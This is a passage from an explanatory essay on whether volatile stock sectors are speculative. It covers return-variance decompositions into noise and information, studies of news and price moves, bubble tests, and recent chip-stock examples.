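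2. They predicted each series from the previous five days of all three. Whatever the prediction missed was that day's shock. They assumed that a market shock can affect the stock's order flow and return on the same day, and that an order-flow shock can affect its return, but not the other way round.
3. They used the fitted equations to trace how the stock's price responds to each kind of shock. The total response by day 15 is the shock's lasting effect.
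4. They counted the lasting effects of each day's shocks as information. The rest of the day's return, apart from the average drift, is noise.
5. They calculated the variance of each part and divided it by the sum of the variances.

Suppose an unexpected burst of buying raises a price by 0.90% on the day, but the price then settles 0.45% above where it started. Half of the first day's return is information and half is noise. If the price falls 0.16% the next day without any new shock, that whole fall is noise.

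Slow reactions to news also count as noise. If good news eventually raises a price by 2% but the price rises only 1% on the first day, that day's return is the sum of 2% from information and −1% from noise.

On average, noise accounted for 31% of the variance of daily returns. Public information about the company accounted for 37%, private information revealed through trading for 24%, and market-wide information for 8%.

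Noise should make up a smaller share of the variance in returns over longer periods. Brogaard and colleagues calculate from earlier research that it made up about 82% of the variance from one trade to the next in 1989. If a typical pricing error halved every day, a noise share of 31% in daily returns would fall to about 4% in monthly returns. One study they cite found that the temporary effects of large orders fade at roughly that rate. Another estimated that temporary price changes make up a quarter of monthly variance, which would mean that many errors last much longer.

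### Noise by company size and industry

The table shows each component's share of daily variance, with companies grouped first by market value and then by industry.

| Group | Noise | Public company information | Private company information | Market-wide information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest quarter | 35.6% | 37.0% | 21.9% | 5.6% |
| Second-smallest quarter | 28.7% | 37.4% | 25.0% | 8.8% |
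| Second-largest quarter | 21.1% | 36.8% | 27.9% | 14.2% |
| Largest quarter | 16.9% | 31.7% | 30.3% | 21.1% |
| Health care | 27.3% | 38.0% | 27.0% | 7.7% |
| High technology | 28.1% | 37.1% | 25.3% | 9.5% |
| Manufacturing, energy and utilities | 30.4% | 35.3% | 24.3% | 10.0% |
| Consumer goods and retail | 31.9% | 36.4% | 23.7% | 8.0% |
| Other industries | 33.6% | 36.8% | 21.9% | 7.8% |

The noise share is twice as large for the smallest companies as for the largest, probably because a single order moves the price more when few people trade a stock. It differs by only six percentage points across industries. Some of that gap remains after controlling for company size and other characteristics, so industry seems to matter a little.

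None of these industries is dominated by noise, since information accounts for about two-thirds or more of the variance in each. Company size is a better guide to noisy prices than industry. However, the five groups are broad and cover only the United States, so narrower sectors, or Indian ones, could differ more.

High-technology companies had some of the most noise in absolute terms, but they also had the most information, so their noise share was below average. A volatile sector's prices can therefore contain a lot of noise and still be at least as informative as those of other sectors.

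The results by size support the belief that small-company prices are noisier. But this kind of noise reverses, so it should make small companies easier to forecast, whereas Sen and Datta Chaudhuri expected a large random component to make them harder to forecast. Part of the noise arises because some trades take place at the higher buying price and others at the lower selling price. Investors would have to pay that difference to trade on the reversals, so they may still be unable to profit.

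### From single stocks to a sector index

These proportions apply to individual stocks, and an index averages much of the noise away. Suppose a typical stock's variance is 100, with 8 from market-wide information, 61 from company information and 31 from noise. If company information and noise are independent across stocks, an equally weighted index of 100 such stocks has a variance of 8 + 0.61 + 0.31, or about 8.9. Noise accounts for only 3.5% of that variance.

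A concentrated sector index diversifies away less noise than a broad index does. The BSE's limits would allow weights of 33%, 15% and 15% for the top three companies. If 17 others share the rest equally, the index is only as diversified as one with about six equally weighted stocks, and noise makes up 22% of its variance.

The calculation leaves out news that affects a whole sector. Including it would lower the noise share. Pricing errors can also be shared across stocks, which would raise the noise share. When investors withdraw money from a sector fund, for example, the fund may sell all its holdings at once and push their prices down together. Brogaard and colleagues expect less noise in the market as a whole than in single stocks, but they did not estimate how much an index contains.

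### What the split depends on

The 31% noise share depends partly on giving more weight to volatile stocks. With equal weights, it is 23%. The division between public and private information is also uncertain, because the method doesn't use news data. It classifies a lasting price move as private information if order flow explains it, and as public information if neither order flow nor the market does. A company announcement that prompts heavy trading can therefore count as private information.

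The method treats any pricing error that lasts longer than 15 days as information, which matters most when judging speculation. *Black was right* (2017) estimates that stock indices take about six years to return towards value. If buyers overpriced a sector for three years, the method would count most of the rise as information, so a low noise share can't rule out a bubble.

Estimation error, by contrast, raises the measured noise share. The equation for a stock's return has 15 coefficients on past values and only about 250 days of data. If the price were a pure random walk, those coefficients would still explain about 15/250, or 6%, of the variance by chance, and the method would count this as noise. Errors in the three lasting effects would add a similar amount, so the method would report a noise share of about 11% for a stock with no pricing error. This could explain much of the 17% for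 the largest companies. It should affect all industries about equally, so comparisons between industries are more reliable than the noise share for any one of them.

The measure responds to real changes in information. When brokerage firms merged or closed, some companies lost analysts for reasons unrelated to the companies' own business. Each lost analyst lowered the share of public information by about 1.5 percentage points and raised the noise share by 0.7 points.

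### Large market moves without news

Another approach is to start with the news and measure how much of the market's movement it explains. Cutler, Poterba and Summers (1988), in *What Moves Stock Prices?*, did this for monthly US returns from 1926 to 1985. Surprises in seven measures, including dividends, industrial production and interest rates, explained slightly less than a fifth of the variance. Even with less restrictive methods, they had difficulty explaining more than a third.

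Wars, elections and other major events did not explain the remaining variance. On 49 days with important news between 1941 and 1987, the S&P index moved by 1.46% on average, compared with 0.56% on all days. It fell by 6.6% on the Monday after President Eisenhower's heart attack in 1955, but such days are rare. Cutler and colleagues also looked up the *New York Times*'s explanations for the 50 largest daily moves since 1946. The newspaper could find "no basic reason" for a fall of 6.7% in September 1946. Cutler and colleagues concluded that it would be difficult to explain even half of the variance with public news.

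Fair (2002), in *Events That Shook the Market*, searched newswires for the causes of large moves in S&P 500 futures that took between one and five minutes. He found 69 events between 1982 and 1999, most of them related to monetary policy, but even with such precise timing, many of the large moves had no matching event.

Newspapers now explain large stock market moves more often than they used to. For *What Triggers Stock Market Jumps?*, Baker, Bloom and colleagues (2021) had people read next-day reports on the 1,179 days between 1900 and 2023 when the US market moved by at least 2.5%. Journalists gave no reason for 17% of these moves, and that share fell from about 35% to 10% over the past 90 years. In a small sample of ordinary days, 43% of reports gave no reason.

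But a journalist can name a cause that is far too small to justify the move. CBS News' *What moves stock prices?* reports that a later repeat of the study by Cutler and colleagues found that large moves had, if anything, become harder to explain by economic news.

Prices can move without news for reasons other than pricing error. Cutler and colleagues suggest that investors may have re-examined old information and changed their minds, and traders may also have acted on private information. Whether the price later reverses is better evidence about pricing error than whether there was news.

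### Measuring news with text analysis

In *Information, Trading, and Volatility*, Boudoukh, Feldman and colleagues (2019) used software to pick out news about events that matter to a company's value, such as earnings reports or mergers. Their sample covered 896 S&P 500 companies between 2000 and 2015, according to Ramtohul's (2019) summary of the same name. News accounted for 49.6% of company-specific variance overnight, but only 12.4% during trading hours.

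*Which News Moves Stock Prices?*, an earlier paper by the same team (Boudoukh, Feldman and colleagues, 2012), found that after extreme moves, prices tended to reverse if the software had identified no relevant news, and to continue slightly in the same direction if it had. *Stock Returns After Major Price Shocks* found the same difference using analysts' reports as a sign of new information. Both results fit Black's distinction between noise and information.

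News can also cause pricing errors if traders overreact to it. *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News* (2026) analysed 4.57 million articles about roughly 3,000 US stocks. The average price move in the direction of the news was 2.8 times as large at the end of the publication day as it was twenty days later, so nearly two-thirds of the initial move had reversed.

The figures are much smaller in studies that try to explain returns from the content of the news. Wang, Rachev and Fabozzi found in *Accounting for News* (2026) that the text of companies' official announcements to US regulators accounted for 5.5% of the variance of returns on the days concerned. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), two AI models given all of a day's news about a company explained only 0.25% and 0.82% of the variance specific to its stock.

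These figures and the 49.6% measure different things, so they don't conflict. Suppose a company's overnight variance is 1 without news and 4 with it, and news arrives on a quarter of nights. The average variance is 1.75, of which news adds 0.75, or 43%. This calculation requires only that prices move more when news arrives. To explain the returns themselves, a model must also estimate the direction and size of each price move from the text, and these depend on what investors already expected.

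Once the better of the two AI models was given the size of the price move, its explanations accounted for 15.8% of the stock-specific variance. But the moves it could explain were no more likely to last than other moves.

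## When a sector deserves to be called speculative

Pricing errors are closer than volatility to what people mean by speculation, but prices can also be wrong because traders are slow or short of cash. An analyst who calls a sector speculative because its index has a large random component wrongly assumes that such a component makes the sector unpredictable and that an unpredictable sector must be speculative.

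### From a large random part to speculation

In an illustrative pair of indices, the calm one follows a random walk with a monthly volatility of 2%. The volatile one has a monthly volatility of 8% but swings around a steady trend, and a fifth of any gap between the index and its trend closes each month. When the volatile index is 10% below trend, a forecaster who knows the trend expects it to gain 2% on the trend in the next month. Such forecasts explain 10% of the variance of its monthly changes, while no forecast explains any of the variance for the calm index.

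The 12-month decomposition that Sen and Datta Chaudhuri use would leave a typical remainder of 2.0% for the calm index and 7.8% for the volatile one. The volatile index would look about four times as random, although it is the only one of the two that can be forecast.

Unpredictable returns do not show that a sector is speculative, because careful pricing also makes returns unpredictable, as in Samuelson's proof. The calm index could be a random walk without any speculation, simply because investors never pay more than their latest estimates of future earnings justify.

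Sen and Datta Chaudhuri also argue that speculation in a sector produces a large random component. Even if it always did, a large random component would not show that a sector is speculative, because ordinary news could produce one too. Sectors with a large random component are also not a promising source of the speculative gains that Sen and Datta Chaudhuri mention, because a bet on movements that nobody can forecast has no expected gain beyond the normal reward for holding shares.

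Some people use "speculative" simply to mean risky. In that sense, a sector's volatility is enough to tell whether it is speculative, and a decomposition adds nothing. Economists use the word in more specific senses, and showing that a sector fits each one takes different evidence.

### Buying to resell

In 1978 Michael Harrison and David Kreps defined investors as speculating if the right to resell a share makes them willing to pay more for it than they would if they had to keep it forever.

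Suppose a company will publish a report next year that is equally likely to be good or bad. Two investors will interpret it differently, and each has enough money to buy all the shares.

| | After a good report | After a bad report | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the first investor | 120 | 80 | 100 |
| Value to the second investor | 110 | 90 | 100 |
| Price the higher bidder pays | 120 | 90 | 105 |

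Either investor would pay 100 for a share they had to keep. But an owner who can sell will get 120 or 90, so today's price is 105 (ignoring interest). The extra 5 is a resale premium, which depends on short selling being difficult. Otherwise, whoever thought the price was too high would bet against the share and push the price down.

The average price after the report is also 105, so nobody can forecast the return between now and then. A price can therefore be speculative in this sense even when R² is zero.

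José Scheinkman and Wei Xiong extended the idea in 2003 by attributing the disagreement to overconfidence. In their model, each group of investors trusts its own information too much, and shares change hands whenever one group becomes more optimistic than the other. The resale premium therefore comes with heavy trading and extra volatility.

Nobody can observe the premium directly, because nobody knows what the owners would pay if they could never sell. Analysts have to rely on indirect signs, such as high trading volume, widely differing earnings forecasts and a high cost of short selling, all of which can have other causes.

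### Shares that are hard to value

In 2006, Malcolm Baker and Jeffrey Wurgler studied which shares respond most to investor sentiment, meaning optimism or pessimism that the facts don't justify. A young company with no profits could be worth very little or a great deal, so investors can defend almost any price for it. Shares in such companies also tend to be expensive to sell short, which makes it harder for better-informed traders to correct the price.

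Baker and Wurgler combined six measures of investor sentiment into one index, including trading volume, the number of companies going public and the first-day gains on their shares. They compared US share returns from the early 1960s to 2001 after periods of high and low sentiment. After low sentiment, small, young, unprofitable and volatile companies earned relatively high returns. After high sentiment, the pattern weakened or reversed, and small companies no longer did better than large ones.

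This partly supports the argument from randomness, because volatile shares do seem more exposed to sentiment. But if sentiment pushes prices too high and they later fall back, returns become more predictable. Baker and Wurgler also calculated their index from the full period, so an investor in 1970 could not have known its value.

### Prices that grow explosively

A third approach looks for prices that rise faster the higher they get. In *Testing for Multiple Bubbles 1*, which appeared in its final form in 2015, Phillips, Shi and Yu (2013) developed the standard test. It uses the regression

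y(t) − y(t−1) = α + βy(t−1) + e(t)

where y is typically the logarithm of a price or the ratio of price to dividends. The full version also includes recent changes. In a random walk, β is zero. If β is negative, the series tends to return to an average, and if β is positive, it tends to accelerate away from one. With a monthly β of 0.05, an index whose logarithm is 0.2 above its starting point would grow about 1% faster per month than it did at the start. At 0.4 above, it would grow 2% faster.

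The test searches for periods when β was positive:

1. Choose an end date, fit the regression to a stretch of data ending there, and calculate the t-statistic of β.
2. Repeat this for every earlier starting date that leaves enough data, and keep the largest t-statistic.
3. Do the same for every later end date.
4. Compare the largest value of all with what the same search finds in simulated random walks. With 400 observations and a minimum stretch of 40, it must exceed 2.21 to be significant at the 5% level. If every stretch had to start at the beginning of the data, 1.50 would be enough.
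5. If the result is significant, date the start of the episode to the first time the value from step 2 exceeds its own threshold, and the end to when it falls back below.

Phillips and colleagues applied the test to the S&P 500's price–dividend ratio from 1871 to 2010. It detected the dot-com boom and the periods around the crashes of 1929 and 1987. It also flagged the banking panic of 1907 and the crash of 1974, so a positive result does not always mean prices were too high.

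Prices can also accelerate for good reasons. Phillips and colleagues acknowledge that changes in the return investors require can cause temporary explosive growth. *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulates markets in which a new technology raises dividend growth for some years and then matures. Investors anticipate this correctly, and there is no bubble. Yet a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% found explosive growth in 93% of samples when applied to detrended log prices, and in all samples when applied to the price–dividend ratio.

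The test can also miss speculation. A resale premium that stays at 5% of the price doesn't accelerate, so the test won't detect it.

### What happens after an industry doubles

Eugene Fama objected to the word "bubble". He defined it as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline" and argued that nobody had found a systematic way to identify one. In *Bubbles for Fama* (2018), Greenwood, Shleifer and You tested this claim on US industries between 1926 and 2014.

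"Bubbles for Fama" defines a run-up as an industry returning at least 100% over two years and beating the market by at least 100 percentage points over the same period. It also requires a return of at least 50% over five years, to exclude industries that were only recovering from an earlier fall. The paper identifies 40 such run-ups. It defines a crash as a fall of 40% or more from any point within the next two years. The table shows what happened at different thresholds for the two-year return.

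| Minimum rise | Run-ups | Crashed | Average return over the next two years, relative to the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | 3% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 0% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | −14% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | −10% |

In an ordinary two-year period, an industry had a 14% chance of a crash. After an industry's price had doubled, the chance was almost four times as high, but the average return still matched the market's. The 21 industries that crashed lost 42% on average over the two years and the other 19 gained 46%, so the losses and gains roughly cancelled out.

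Greenwood and colleagues repeated the test on sectors in other countries and found 107 run-ups. Half of them ended in a crash, compared with 24% of ordinary periods, and average returns again matched the market's.

A sector's crash risk can be predictable even when its average return is not. Suppose part of a sector's price is pure bubble and has a 5% chance of vanishing each month. To offset that risk, the bubble must grow by about 5.3% in every month it survives. Its average return is then zero (ignoring interest), but it has a 71% chance of bursting within two years. Greenwood and colleagues note that recent evidence has not favoured theories in which investors knowingly hold such a bubble, but the arithmetic applies to any price that rises quickly until it collapses.

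Much of Fama's argument still holds. Histories of bubbles mostly describe the ones that burst, but many industries whose share prices double keep rising. US health care shares doubled between April 1976 and April 1978, then gained more than 65% a year for the next three years. Even when a crash came, prices first rose another 30% on average and peaked about six months after the run-up met the study's threshold. An investor who bet against the industry at once could have run out of money before being proved right. Greenwood and colleagues also accept that a crash doesn't prove the earlier price was irrational, because investors may have had good reason for optimism until they got bad news.

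Over the two years after a doubling, the industries returned on average 10 percentage points less than a safe investment, whereas industries normally returned 21 points more. The whole market did just as badly, so a run-up may have signalled poor returns for shares in general. But there were so few episodes that the standard error of the 10-point shortfall is about 11 points.

Fama's argument also considers only past prices. Greenwood and colleagues found that other features of a run-up helped to predict low returns, including rising volatility, many new share issues, a sudden acceleration in price and larger gains among younger companies. At least five features remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number they had tried. High trading volume was not among them, because it was common both in run-ups that crashed and in those that didn't. The 40 run-ups are not independent,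 since four of them belong to the dot-com boom, but volatility and share issues also helped to predict returns abroad.

### Small caps

The main argument for calling small caps speculative is their exposure to investor sentiment. Baker and Wurgler found that small US companies were among the most exposed. The prices of these companies also contain proportionally more noise than those of large companies.

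The evidence on the Indian index is much weaker. The index's remainder was only slightly larger than that of consumer durables. Sen and Datta Chaudhuri's data also contain no trading volumes, short-selling costs or estimates of the companies' value, so they can't show a resale premium or exposure to sentiment.

They do allow a rough check for a run-up. The index more than doubled between August 2013 and August 2015, but it ended only 20% above its average for August 2010. That is well short of the 50% that Greenwood and colleagues require over five years, so they would probably treat the rise as a recovery. Nothing in the index's behaviour between 2010 and 2015 shows that it was speculative then, although small companies in general may well be prone to speculation.

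### Chip stocks in 2025 and 2026

The PHLX Semiconductor index, which tracks 30 chip companies, more than doubled in under six months, from 7,083 at the end of 2025 to a record 14,635 on 22 June 2026. *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the index then fell by 20.6% in July, 15.4% in October and 11.7% in November. The October and November falls together came to 25.3%. At the end of November the index was 35.5% below its record but still up 33% for the year.

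The index was clearly volatile, but the fall alone doesn't show that there was a bubble. A random walk with a monthly volatility of 10% would fall at least this far in about 2% of two-month periods.

The fall doesn't quite meet Greenwood and colleagues' definition of a crash either. EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop* (2026) gives a close of 8,409 for 20 November, which is 42.5% below the record. But their definition uses monthly returns, and by the end of November no month had ended with a fall of 40%.

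Formal tests for bubbles in the AI boom have given conflicting results. *Speculative bubbles in the recent AI boom* (Basele, Phillips and Shi, 2025) reported bubbles in the Nasdaq index and in six of the seven largest US technology companies, including the chip designer Nvidia, between December 2022 and January 2025.

Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, argued that an older version of the test wrongly identifies changes in volatility as explosive growth. The older version flagged 11 of the 12 technology companies they studied from 2022 to 2026. Their own version, which allows for changing volatility, flagged six. Four of the six were the chip companies Nvidia, Broadcom, TSMC and Micron. The flagged episodes at TSMC and Micron began in the autumn of 2025 and were still under way when the data ended. The test found no bubble in the Nasdaq index.

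Even these results are weaker than they look. Sarkar and Wells set the threshold so that a random walk would trigger a false alarm about 10% of the time, so about one of the 12 companies would trigger an alarm by chance. Micron was the only company whose 95% confidence interval for the growth coefficient excluded a random walk. An episode in this test can also end without a crash. Sarkar and Wells date the end of Nvidia's episode to September 2024, but the shares traded at about $147 that November and at $153 two years later, after falling by 25% in a single month.

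Chen and colleagues asked whether technology could explain the Nasdaq's rise. They estimated how the index had moved with productivity, patents and investment in information technology before 2020, then subtracted the part of later prices that this relation explained. The remainder showed no explosive growth between 2020 and 2025. For Nvidia, the standard test strongly indicated explosive growth, but this result disappeared after a similar adjustment for the company's revenue and research spending.

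The adjustment may remove too much. If AI companies raise money at inflated share prices and spend it on chips, the boom increases Nvidia's revenue, and the method counts that increase as a sound reason for a higher price. Chen and colleagues therefore say their result does not rule out speculation. The same problem affects newer figures. According to EconoTimes, Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to 25 October 2026 was 103% higher than a year earlier. This growth could justify a much higher share price, but only if the demand lasts.

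None of these studies tested the PHLX index itself, and all of them used data from before its June peak. Results for a few companies may not apply to the whole sector. In November 2026, for example, Nvidia's shares fell by 25% while Broadcom's fell by less than 1%. The tests suggest that some chip share prices accelerated, but they do not show how much of the rise was speculative.

### What volatility and predictability leave open

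Every combination of volatility and predictability can occur with or without speculation.

| Volatility | Predictability | Without speculation | With speculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Utilities whose prices react at once to small pieces of news | Shares with a small, steady resale premium |
| Low | High | Rarely traded shares whose recorded prices react late | Shares that climb gently because each buyer counts on a later one |
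| High | Low | Drug companies awaiting trial results | A bubble that could burst in any month |
| High | High | Shares whose required return rises and falls with fear of recession | Shares that popular enthusiasm pushes too high and that later fall back |

Before calling a sector speculative, an analyst needs evidence that its price exceeds a reasonable estimate of what the companies will earn for their owners, and evidence of why investors are paying the difference. The second kind could be strong disagreement among investors combined with costly short selling, which suggests a resale premium, or a record of poor returns after periods of high sentiment. Explosive price growth is a reason to look for this evidence but can't replace it.
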